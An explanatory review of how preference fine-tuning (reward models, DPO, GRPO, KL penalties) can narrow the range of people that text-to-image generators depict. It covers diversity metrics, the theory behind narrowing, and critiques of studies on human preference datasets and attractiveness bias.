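# Does preference fine-tuning make image generators depict people more uniformly?

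## How preference fine-tuning works and what it means for depictions to become uniform

A text-to-image model is a neural network that generates a picture from a written prompt. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, much of it from the web, which teaches it what pictures generally look like, including dull and ugly ones. Many developers then train the model further so that its pictures get higher ratings from people, or from a model of people's taste. This later training is called preference fine-tuning, and the model just before it is called the base model.

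Many prompts ask for a person, such as "a doctor" or "someone reading on a train", without specifying gender, ethnicity, age or looks. These are called neutral prompts. Each image still has to show a person with particular traits, so a pattern emerges over many images, and preference fine-tuning can change that pattern. The worry is that the images will show fewer kinds of people, who look more alike and perhaps match stereotypes more often.

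### How noise becomes a particular person

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both learn to undo noise. In the flow-matching version, which Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, lay out for a generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, training takes a real image $x_0$ and blends it with random noise $\epsilon$:

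$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

At $t=0$ the blend is the clean image, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The network receives the blend, $t$ and the caption, and learns to predict $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the image to the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from new random noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction, which the network predicts again at each step. Xu and colleagues use 40 steps.

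If the steps add no randomness, the starting noise determines everything the prompt leaves open. A prompt for a doctor gives the same doctor every time until the noise changes. Each prompt therefore has a distribution of possible people, which in practice can be estimated by generating many pictures and counting the kinds of people who appear.

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, switched off their fine-tuning for one range of steps at a time. They found that the early steps mostly determine what is in the picture and the late steps its fine detail. A doctor's apparent gender and age are therefore probably set early. Xu and colleagues aim their preference fine-tuning mainly at the early steps, because training on all 40 steps led to reward hacking within a few iterations, meaning that flaws in the scorer gave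 images high scores even as they came to look worse.

### From people's choices to a score

Preference data starts with people looking at pictures. Typically annotators see two or more images for one prompt and pick or rank them. Engineers then train a reward model, a network that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns one number. The standard recipe for pairs, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of image $w$ beating image $l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

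$$P(w \text{ beats } l) = \sigma(R_w - R_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_w - R_l)}}$$

A gap of 1 means a predicted chance of about 73 percent that $w$ wins. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices. The procedure can't distinguish between reasons for a choice, because an annotator who liked the lighting and one who liked the face leave the same record.

The most common reward models in research differ in where the human choices came from and what the annotators had to judge. PickScore was trained on choices from Pick-a-Pic, a web app where anonymous users typed their own prompts and chose between two results. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes the instruction to users as "Click the image you personally prefer."

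ImageReward was trained on human judgments from a more structured task. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators first graded each image for prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images consistently with those grades. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' requests.

The Human Preference Score (HPS) series also uses rankings. For HPSv2, the researchers took DiffusionDB prompts, edited them with a language model to raise their quality and remove bias, and generated images with ten models. According to Abdel Magid and colleagues, annotators had to consider prompt match and image quality, with quality taking precedence. Mannering and colleagues add that annotators also had to consider "personal aesthetic appeal". PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 were trained only on AI-generated images, while the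 newer HPSv3 was also trained on real images.

LAION-Aesthetics is a simpler model that rates an image's attractiveness from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. It consists of a linear layer on top of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions.

Mannering and colleagues suspect that asking annotators for their personal preferences encourages them to favor pretty faces. They have also found biases in how reward models score people, as have Abdel Magid and colleagues. At least one industry generator was deliberately trained to produce prettier faces. To train it, Xu and colleagues combined three reward models, which score the match with the prompt, aesthetics and portraits. They trained the portrait model on annotators' absolute scores for facial attractiveness and for realistic skin and hair, to capture "the standards of human beauty", and gave it extra weight on portrait prompts.

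### From preferences to different pictures

The most direct method treats the whole chain of sampling steps as one long calculation. Since the reward model is itself a neural network, engineers can compute how the score would change if each weight of the generator moved a little, and then move every weight in the direction that raises the score. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, call their version DRaFT. They got the best return on computing power by tracing the score back through the last sampling step alone. AlignProp, the method of Prabhudesai and colleagues, goes back a random number of steps, up to 50. They chose this after tracing through every step had left them, within two training epochs, with a model that produced the same image whatever the prompt. (They later withdrew the manuscript because subsequent work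 had absorbed its content, according to a survey by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Visual Generation in the New Era*.)

Clark and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal, with LAION-Aesthetics as the reward. The pictures improved at first but eventually became near copies of one another. The result shows that the method can narrow a model's output. It is weak evidence of how much narrowing a normal training run causes, because the prompts were for animals rather than people and a developer with a product to ship would presumably stop earlier.

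Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without a separate reward model during training. It takes pairs of a preferred image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$ for the same prompt, and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability of an image under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the base model. Training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

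The pairs can come from people or from software. In the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), on a generator from the Chinese company Meituan, annotators scored six candidate images per prompt from 1 to 5. The team discarded the images that scored 3 and paired high-scoring images with low-scoring ones. *NextStep-1* (2025) instead used ImageReward to score the images, drawing each winner from the top 4 candidates and each loser from the remaining 12. Whatever ImageReward has learned about faces then passes into the generator without further human review.

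Policy-gradient methods learn by trial and error. Flow-GRPO, the best-known one for flow-matching models, generates a group of images for one prompt, scores each with a reward model, and computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Training then makes the sampling steps that led to above-average images more likely and those that led to below-average images less likely, while limiting the size of each update. A flow-matching model normally adds no randomness during sampling, so Flow-GRPO adds a little noise at every step to let training explore different sampling paths.

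Dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If four portraits are equally good but the reward model scores them slightly differently because of who is in them, that slight difference affects training as strongly as a large one would. Xu and colleagues drop prompts for which the base model's images all receive nearly the same reward. This removes some of these cases, though they did it for efficiency.

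Developers often add a KL penalty to preference fine-tuning, a term that grows as the tuned model's output distribution moves away from the base model's. The formula for the tuned distribution determines how much variety the penalty can preserve.

Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model's weights. The system generates $n$ images for a prompt, scores them with a reward model and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. To the user, the effect can resemble fine-tuning, because the people shown are more often the kinds that the reward model scores highly. Noise optimization also leaves the weights fixed, and raises one image's reward by adjusting the random noise it starts from.

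### Which generators have had this treatment

Wu and colleagues read ten technical reports from April 2025 to April 2026 on leading generators and found the same four stages in all ten: pretraining, continued training on cleaner data, supervised fine-tuning on selected images, and reinforcement learning. They count DPO as reinforcement learning, along with GRPO and its variants.

Individual reports confirm this in varying detail, though "human preference" only loosely describes some of the training. ByteDance's *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) includes a stage of human feedback alignment. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using DPO at large scale and GRPO for finer adjustments, and the *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two methods in the same order. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a GRPO variant with proprietary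 reward models that target style, composition and lighting, among other things. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes an in-house reward model trained on pairs derived from a rule of thumb instead of the usual annotation.

In August 2026, Mannering and colleagues checked the release documents of all 18 open-weight models on the LMArena leaderboard, where users vote between pairs of images. They found preference tuning for 10 models and none for 3 (FLUX.1 Kontext, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and BAGEL), and could not tell for the other 5 (Ideogram 4.0 and four FLUX models). The count excludes closed systems such as OpenAI's GPT Image 2, and Wu and colleagues call their own interpretation of the closed systems speculative.

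Knowing that a generator went through preference fine-tuning isn't enough to tell what that stage changed, because supervised fine-tuning comes just before it. Wu and colleagues describe outputs becoming less diverse as supervised fine-tuning deepens, with sharper and more conventional images. They blame the training loss, which they say tolerates dropping rare cases, but this is doubtful because ordinary likelihood training penalizes a model for leaving out what is in its data. The choice of training data is a simpler explanation. Alibaba's team selected clear, bright, detailed and photorealistic images for this stage, and a hand-picked set can easily be narrow. Either way, a comparison that starts from the raw pretrained model would attribute changes to preference tuning that happened earlier.

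A fair comparison also holds guidance constant. Most generators run the network with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference, which ties the picture more closely to the text. Xu and colleagues build this guidance into the weights of their final model in a last stage of training, so differences between their base and final models could partly reflect different guidance settings.

### Three outcomes that the word "uniform" covers

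Suppose a base model answers the prompt "a doctor" with 70 men and 30 women in 100 pictures, and the tuned model answers with 90 men and 10 women. The group shares have changed, a group share being the fraction of images in which the person appears to belong to a given group. Two formulas express how spread out the shares $p_i$ are. Simpson's diversity index is the probability that two randomly drawn images show people from different groups:

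$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

For the base model it is $1 - (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.42$, and for the tuned model $1 - (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18$. Shannon entropy measures how uncertain one is about the group of the next person, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It falls from 0.88 to 0.47. With two groups, both measures are highest when the split is even, at 0.5 and 1 bit, and zero when only one group appears.

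Now suppose the tuned model still produces 70 men and 30 women, but all 30 women have the same face, age and white coat. Neither number changes, but there is less within-group variety, the degree to which people within one group differ in face, age, body, dress and setting. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows an example, a set of portraits from a model tuned with Flow-GRPO that look much alike.

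The Vendi Score is one way to detect this. It is calculated from the similarity of every pair of images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives an effective number of distinct images. A hundred pictures with nothing in common score 100, a hundred identical ones score 1, and ten unrelated pictures repeated ten times each score 10. The score depends on how similarity is measured. With a measure that responds mainly to backgrounds and lighting, the 30 identical women could score high if they stand in 30 different hospitals.

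A third possibility is that the tuned model produces 10 men and 90 women. The shares are as uneven as with 90 men and 10 women, so Simpson's index and entropy again fall to 0.18 and 0.47. But the stereotype is that doctors are men, so the outputs have narrowed in the opposite direction from the stereotype. Narrowing is therefore different from stereotype amplification, which is a shift further towards a stereotyped association than some stated benchmark.

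| "A doctor", 100 pictures | Men / women | Simpson's index | Entropy (bits) | Distinct faces among the women | Shift relative to the stereotype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 70 / 30 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 30 of 30 | (benchmark) |
| More men | 90 / 10 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 10 of 10 | towards |
| One face for all women | 70 / 30 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1 of 30 | none |
| Mostly women | 10 / 90 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 90 of 90 | against |

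Amplification can also happen without narrowing. If the images for "a nurse" go from 60 men and 40 women to 40 men and 60 women, they have moved towards the stereotype, but both indices stay the same because they ignore which group is which. Homogenization therefore means that images become less evenly spread across groups, less varied within groups, or both. Whether a stereotype has grown stronger depends on the direction of the shift, which has to be checked separately.

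The measures have to apply to one prompt at a time. A model that draws every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman has an index of zero for each prompt, but pooling equal numbers of the two sets of pictures raises the index to 0.5, the maximum for two groups. The sample also has to be large enough. With 100 pictures, a share of 70 percent has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a move to 90 percent is very unlikely to be chance. With 10 pictures, the standard error is about 14 points, and the same move could easily be chance.

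"Entropy" also has two other meanings in this literature, and neither measures group shares. Policy entropy is the randomness of the generator's individual sampling steps. Tan and colleagues show that in flow-matching models a preset noise schedule fixes this randomness, so policy entropy stays constant even as the images become more alike. Their alternative, perceptual entropy, measures the spread of image features from a vision network. It is closer to a measure of variety within groups than of group shares, and it too depends on what the vision network detects.

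### Who counts as what

Calculating a group's share requires someone or something to assign the people in the pictures to groups. Researchers sometimes use human annotators but more often use an attribute classifier, a model that labels perceived gender, ethnicity, age or attractiveness. The labels describe perceived attributes because a generated doctor has an appearance but no gender identity or ancestry. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) stress this point in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, a review of 36 papers, and add that one can never infer race or ethnicity from an image. They found that many studies nonetheless treat skin tone, race and ethnicity as interchangeable, and that only 6 of the 36 considered more than two genders.

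Classifiers also make more mistakes on some people than on others. Wan and colleagues cite evidence of bias in automated classifiers and human annotators. One paper in their survey found that a popular model for answering questions about images fails on pictures of two people. Error rates can be substantial even on clean portraits. The attractiveness predictor that Mannering and colleagues built agrees with the human label, attractive or not, on 81 percent of held-out celebrity photographs, and they stress that those labels record the judgment of one group of annotators.

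If tuning doesn't change a classifier's error rates, the classifier will usually understate a change in shares. The problem is harder when tuning does change them. Suppose human viewers would count 30 women among 100 pictures of doctors, both before and after tuning, and the classifier tends to label women with short hair and no make-up as men. Before tuning, it misses 6 of the 30. After tuning, nearly all the women have long hair and make-up, and it misses 1. The measured share of women rises from 24 to 29 percent although the pictures show no more women than before, so a loss of variety among the women is recorded as a gain in gender balance. Having people label a sample from both models would reveal this, provided they don't know which model made which picture.

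The result also depends on the benchmark. Most of the classifier-based studies that Wan and colleagues reviewed compare group shares with parity, an equal split, while others use real-world statistics or the training data. If men hold 70 percent of the jobs in an occupation and tuning raises their share of a model's images from 50 to 65 percent, the model has become more stereotyped relative to parity or the base model. It has also moved closer to the employment figures, though it still shows slightly too many women by that measure.

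Population figures are hard to use as a benchmark because their categories have to match those used for the images. Wan and colleagues mention a finding that Stable Diffusion gave dark skin to over 80 percent of "inmates", while people of color make up less than half of the US prison population. The gap is large enough to be worrying, but it compares a skin tone with a social category, and the same survey warns elsewhere against confusing the two. The base model is the natural benchmark for measuring what preference fine-tuning does, because only that comparison isolates the fine-tuning step, though it doesn't show whether the base model was acceptable to begin with.

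## Why maximizing a reward can narrow who appears in the pictures

Suppose a developer trains a generator only to maximize its average reward. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so for any prompt the best possible model produces the single highest-scoring image every time. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* and stress that this collapse to one image can happen even when the reward model has no flaws.

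In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine that only 51 percent of people prefer one of two answers to a question. An accurate reward model scores that answer slightly higher, so a language model that maximizes the reward gives it every time.

### What a KL penalty preserves

Developers add a KL penalty to prevent this. For a given prompt, let $\pi(x)$ be the tuned model's probability of producing image $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the base model's. With a penalty of weight $b$, training maximizes

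$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(x)] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

To find the best $\pi$, start from a guess:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{b}\right)$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substituting it into $J$ gives an identity that also appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

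$$J(\pi) = b \log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $b \log Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Researchers call it the tilted distribution because it multiplies each image's base probability by $\exp(R/b)$ and then rescales. DPO's loss comes from the same formula, so the argument covers DPO too.

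Fine-tuning can make an image extremely unlikely, even though any image that the base model could produce keeps some probability, a point that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes about the same optimum. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two outputs that are equally likely under the base model and differ in reward by 0.1. At $b = 0.001$, which they call a commonly used value, the output with the higher reward becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

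### From images to groups of people

Adding up the tilted probabilities of all images that show a member of group $g$ gives the group's new share:

$$P^*(g) = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(g)\,M_g}{\sum_h P_{\text{ref}}(h)\,M_h}, \qquad M_g = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\exp(R/b) \mid g\right]$$

Tuning multiplies each group's share by the average of $\exp(R/b)$ over the base model's images of that group, then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

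Take the base model that draws 70 percent of its doctors as men, and suppose that pictures of men score exactly 0.5 higher than otherwise identical pictures of women. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap means that people would choose the man's picture about 62 percent of the time. With $b = 0.25$, the odds of a man grow by a factor of $\exp(0.5/0.25) = 7.39$, and the share of men becomes

$$\frac{0.7 \times 7.39}{0.7 \times 7.39 + 0.3} = 94.5\%$$

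If the women's pictures score 0.5 higher instead, the share of men falls to 24 percent. If the scores are equal, it stays at 70 percent. The table gives the share of men for three penalty weights, with Simpson's diversity index in brackets.

| Penalty weight $b$ | Men score 0.5 higher | No gap | Women score 0.5 higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 79.4% (0.33) | 70% (0.42) | 58.6% (0.49) |
| 0.25 | 94.5% (0.10) | 70% (0.42) | 24.0% (0.36) |
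| 0.05 | over 99.9% (0.00) | 70% (0.42) | under 0.1% (0.00) |

With the strongest penalty and a gap in favor of women, the doctors become more evenly mixed. At $b = 0.25$ the same happens for any gap in women's favor between 0 and 0.42, with an even split at 0.21. So tuning doesn't have to make group shares less even. But the theory does predict that as the penalty weakens, the model concentrates on its highest-scoring images, and if those mostly show one group, that group will dominate the output.

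Which group becomes more common depends on the reward model. The formula doesn't specify a particular mix of people, and pairwise preferences can't express one. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether tuning will make the doctors in the pictures more male, more female or younger, and it gives no general reason to expect stronger stereotypes. In *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video generators, HPSv2.0 shifted a gender-bias score strongly relative to a CLIP baseline, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore barely changed it.

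Each group's share of the pictures can stay the same while the people within it become less varied. Suppose men and women score equally well, but half of the doctors in each group are young and the young ones score 0.5 higher. At $b = 0.25$, the share of young doctors rises from 50 to 88 percent among both men and women, while the split between men and women stays at 70/30. The reward might also mainly narrow other features of the pictures, such as lighting. If it depends only on lighting, the formula predicts more uniform lighting, and the mix of faces changes only to the extent that the base model links certain faces with certain lighting.

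Comparing a reward model's average score for each group can miss a shift in who appears in the pictures. $M_g$ is an average of exponentials, so high scores dominate it, and a group can gain share merely because its scores vary more. For example, if every picture of a woman scores 0, while half the pictures of men score 0.5 and half score −0.5, both groups average 0. But at $b = 0.25$, the share of men rises from 70 to about 90 percent.

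### Why training settles on a few kinds of image

The identity for $J$ means that maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. This is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the model's images instead of the target's. It is large when the model produces images that are very unlikely under the target, but can stay small when the model leaves out likely ones. If the target has two equally probable clusters of images, a model that reproduces one and drops the other has a reverse KL divergence of only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The forward KL divergence, which averages over the target's images, would be infinite.

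In the doctor example, the incentive to keep the minority is weaker still. At the optimum, 5.5 percent of the doctors are women. A model that never draws a woman but is otherwise the same scores $0.25 \times \log(1/0.945)$, or about 0.014, below the best possible $J$. That difference is small next to the reward gap of 0.5, and an optimizer with noisy steps could easily miss it.

Tan and colleagues apply the reverse KL argument to policy-gradient training of flow-matching models. They show that each update, before clipping, moves towards a tilted version of the previous round's model, and blame the loss of variety on this. The moving starting point may matter more than the type of KL. If men's advantage over women stayed at 0.5 and every round reached its target, the share of men would be 94.5 percent after four rounds and 99.2 percent after eight. Real updates are much smaller, but without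 a fixed anchor they add up in the same way.

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that reverse KL causes the narrowing. Its reputation for dropping clusters comes from models too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. In their simulations, a flexible model fits both peaks with either kind of KL. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that when a language model already has several clusters, reverse KL can move one of them towards the target without moving the others. Image generators are flexible, so GX-Chen and colleagues probably have the better explanation, which is that a weak penalty and unequal rewards make the target itself narrow, so even a model that fits it perfectly will be narrow.

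Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mechanism that favors whatever is already common. They model a policy with one adjustable number per outcome and follow the gradient of the average reward. The ratio of two outcomes' probabilities then changes as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is how far outcome $i$'s reward lies above the current average. Suppose 20 percent of the doctor pictures are botched and score 0, and the rest all score 1, with men in 70 percent of these. Men and women have the same advantage, but the men's is multiplied by a larger probability. Solving the equation shows that by the time botched pictures are down to 1 percent, men make up about 87 percent of the good ones, although the reward never distinguished between men and women.

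This would push towards the base model's majority, and so often towards the stereotype. It is unclear how far this applies to image generators. Sinha and colleagues say that collapse happens even with equal rewards, but if *all* rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and their own equation predicts no drift. They also say that a KL penalty doesn't change the equation. That can't be right for a penalty inside the objective, because its optimum keeps the base model's ratio between equally rewarded outcomes. The equation also depends on giving every outcome its own number, whereas an image generator's weights affect all its pictures. In their experiments, GRPO settled on one of four equally rewarded regions of a small grid, even with an entropy term in the objective, but they didn't test images.

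### Weak penalties, long training and reward errors

Many fine-tuning methods do little or nothing to keep the model close to its starting point. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, observe that most methods for fine-tuning diffusion models largely ignore the base model and optimize only the reward. Such methods push the model toward the single image with the highest reward, and how much variety remains depends on when the developer stops training.

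Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures in a single style, although measured image quality was maintained. Adding the penalty preserved variety and lowered the reward only slightly, but training took longer. The average PickScore rose from 21.72 before tuning to 23.31 with the penalty and 23.41 without it. The evidence on variety consists of example pictures, since the paper reports no diversity score.

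Tan and colleagues' results are less favorable to the penalty. They tuned FLUX.1 dev on PickScore and generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. Variety, measured by the Vendi Score on features from the vision network DINO, fell from 5.14 to 2.82 without a penalty and to 3.64 with a penalty of weight 0.001. The penalty prevented about a third of the loss in variety but also reduced the gain in PickScore by more than half. The two teams used different base models and may have trained for different lengths of time, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Neither team counted how often different groups of people appeared in the images.

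A developer has to find the right weight by experiment. Jena and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 50 with DRaFT, at 32 GPU-hours per run. With PickScore as the reward, Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at 0.1 and broke down at values where its larger successor, SDXL, worked well. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) calls 0.001 a moderate weight for a FLUX.2 model. These numbers depend on how each method computes the penalty and scales the reward, so they shouldn't be substituted directly for $b$ in the tilted formula.

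Developers also have a reason to set the weight low. *GARDO* (2025) notes that the penalty slows learning because it pulls the model back towards the base model the developer is trying to improve. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), stronger penalties clearly preserved more diversity but lowered prompt match and preference scores. A team that judges its model by preference scores alone will see the lower scores but not the preserved diversity.

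Errors in the reward model influence what the pictures converge on. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, found that HPSv2.1 gives high scores to glossy, over-smooth images that people rate lower, and that generators tuned on it drift towards that look. They attribute the collapse to such biases. Jena and colleagues' proof shows that a collapse can happen without biases, but biases can still affect who appears in the pictures. If a reward model wrongly favors smooth skin, tuning could remove wrinkles, and with them older people, even though the annotators never asked for that.

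The problem can grow during training, as the generator produces images less like those the reward model was trained on. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports high-scoring images full of visible artifacts across a wide range of rewards.

### Where the argument could fail

The 94.5 percent figure assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that an ordinary KL penalty generally doesn't lead a diffusion or flow-matching model to the tilted distribution. The usual penalty compares the tuned and base models separately for each starting noise. Tuning can change what a given noise turns into, but it can't change how often each noise occurs. If the starting noise alone determined whether a doctor was a man or a woman, the penalized optimum would still have 70 percent men despite the reward gap, rather than the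 94.5 percent the formula gives.

They solve this by adding so much randomness during training that the final image no longer depends on the starting noise. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) points out that this requires very large noise in the early steps, which developers have to cap in practice, so even this method only approximates the formula.

The formula also assumes that an image's reward stays the same throughout training. GRPO violates this assumption because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples. If rewards differ only between images of men and images of women, the rescaled gap is 2.2 when 70 percent of the images show men and 4.4 when 94.5 percent do. The push against women gets stronger as they become rarer, until whole batches contain no women and the gap has no effect. Images in real batches also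 differ in composition and sharpness, which makes the rescaled gap smaller.

Group shares change only if the groups' average scores differ. They can differ even if the reward model doesn't respond to gender or ethnicity itself. If the base model tends to draw female doctors in close-up more often than male doctors, and close-ups score higher, the formula predicts more women. But the formula only reweights pictures that the base model already makes. A real generator could learn to draw everyone in close-up, which would raise the reward without changing the shares.

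These assumptions are testable. A researcher could generate several hundred pictures of doctors with the base model, record each picture's score and perceived group, and estimate $M_g$ before any tuning. The estimate is unreliable for small $b$, because a few top-scoring pictures dominate it, but its direction may still be clear. If the tuned models' shares regularly moved against that direction, reward gaps on the base model's images would be a poor explanation of who appears. A researcher could also tune the same base model on two reward models with opposite gaps. If both runs shifted the shares in the same direction, there would have to be another cause, perhaps the pull towards common outcomes that Sinha and colleagues describe. Long training with little or no penalty would count against the more general prediction of narrowing if it raised the reward substantially but left the pictures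 as varied as before.

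## What people choose when they compare images of people

Reward models learn from human choices, so a preference for certain kinds of people could be in the data before any model is trained. Researchers have looked for such preferences by counting which kinds of people appear in the chosen images in existing datasets and by running an experiment on faces.

### Men and women in two preference datasets

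*From Preferences to Prejudice* counts comparisons in HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2, and Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. The team kept examples that involve one of 42 activities, such as baking, fishing or reading. A language model extracted gender, ethnicity and activity from the captions, and three vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, labeled the people in the pictures. This left 28,783 comparisons in HPDv2 and 14,958 in Pick-a-Pic.

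For gender, the team used only pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. HPDv2 annotators preferred images of men for 18 of the 26 activities with such pairs. Pick-a-Pic users preferred images of women for 11 of 18 activities.

Neither result is strong. If each activity were equally likely to favor men or women, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48 percent of the time. The count also weights every activity equally, whether images of men won 51 or 90 percent of its pairs.

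The images in a pair also differ in more than gender. In HPDv2, they come from different generators, or one is a real photograph (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023, *Human Preference Score v2*). Suppose generator A makes better pictures than generator B and wins 70 percent of their comparisons, regardless of who is shown. If A draws men 70 percent of the time and B 50 percent, men will win 58 percent of the man-woman pairs even though no annotator cared about gender. Pick-a-Pic has the same problem because it mixed several generators and guidance settings, and users clearly liked some of these better than others (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023, *Pick-a-Pic*).

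Prompts that specify a gender are another problem. About a quarter of the training prompts in HPDv2 are captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with captions such as "A man is doing a trick on a skateboard." A picture of a woman doesn't match that prompt, so if it loses the comparison, that isn't evidence of a preference for men. *From Preferences to Prejudice* describes no step that removes such prompts.

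The comparisons aren't independent either. When an HPDv2 annotator ranks four images, the ranking counts as six choices. In Pick-a-Pic, the winning image stays on screen and is compared with a new one, so one well-liked picture of a woman can win many times. The opposite results for the two datasets could therefore come from their prompts, generators or annotators, or from chance.

### What the ethnicity shares can't show

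In the same analysis, White people made up 43.34 percent of the ethnicity preferences in HPDv2 and 40.08 percent in Pick-a-Pic, followed by East Asian and Indian people. An even split among the seven groups would give each about 14 percent. The researchers interpret the figures as a strong preference for White people.

That doesn't follow unless the shares are corrected for how often each group appeared in the pairs, and neither the main text nor the appendix describes such a correction. The title of the appendix table describes it as a distribution of ethnicity across the datasets. If 43 percent of the people in the images were White and annotators chose at random, about 43 percent of the winners would be White. If 50 percent were White, a 43 percent share of winners would mean White people lost more often than they won. The finding that Black people did well in pictures of baking, and East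 Asian people in pictures of fishing, has the same problem.

A better measure would use only pairs in which one image shows a White person and the other shows someone from another group. If people chose the image of the White person about half the time, there would be no sign of a preference, provided the generators were equally good.

A reward model learns from differences between the two images in a pair, so a pair showing two White people can't train it to favor White people, even though the pair always adds a White person to the count of winners. The uncorrected share of White people among the winners would matter more if a developer fine-tuned a generator on the winning images alone, because the generator would then learn to copy their mix of people.

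The ethnicity labels are also less reliable than the gender labels. When the team checked its labeling method on generated videos, the labels matched the majority of human annotators in 99.0 percent of cases for gender but only 83.3 percent for ethnicity. Accuracy could well be lower on the preference datasets, which include paintings and fantasy art.

### An experiment with attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues avoided many of these problems by choosing the images themselves. They recruited 51 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and kept 47 after exclusions. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. Half of the faces were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and half came from a diffusion model trained on such portraits, but all were presented as AI-generated.

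Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". They then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

The main test compared the two real photographs in each set, since neither could contain flaws from a generator. For each participant, the researchers calculated how much more attractive, on average, that person found the higher-ranked photograph. Participants tended to favor the faces they found more attractive, both when ranking by fidelity (p = 0.0018) and by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). They also favored faces they found trustworthy, though the evidence was weaker, and showed no significant preference for familiar ones.

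Participants rated the attractiveness of faces they had already ranked, and Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking may have influenced the ratings. Someone who has just ranked a face first may be inclined to call it attractive. Ratings from a separate group would have avoided this problem.

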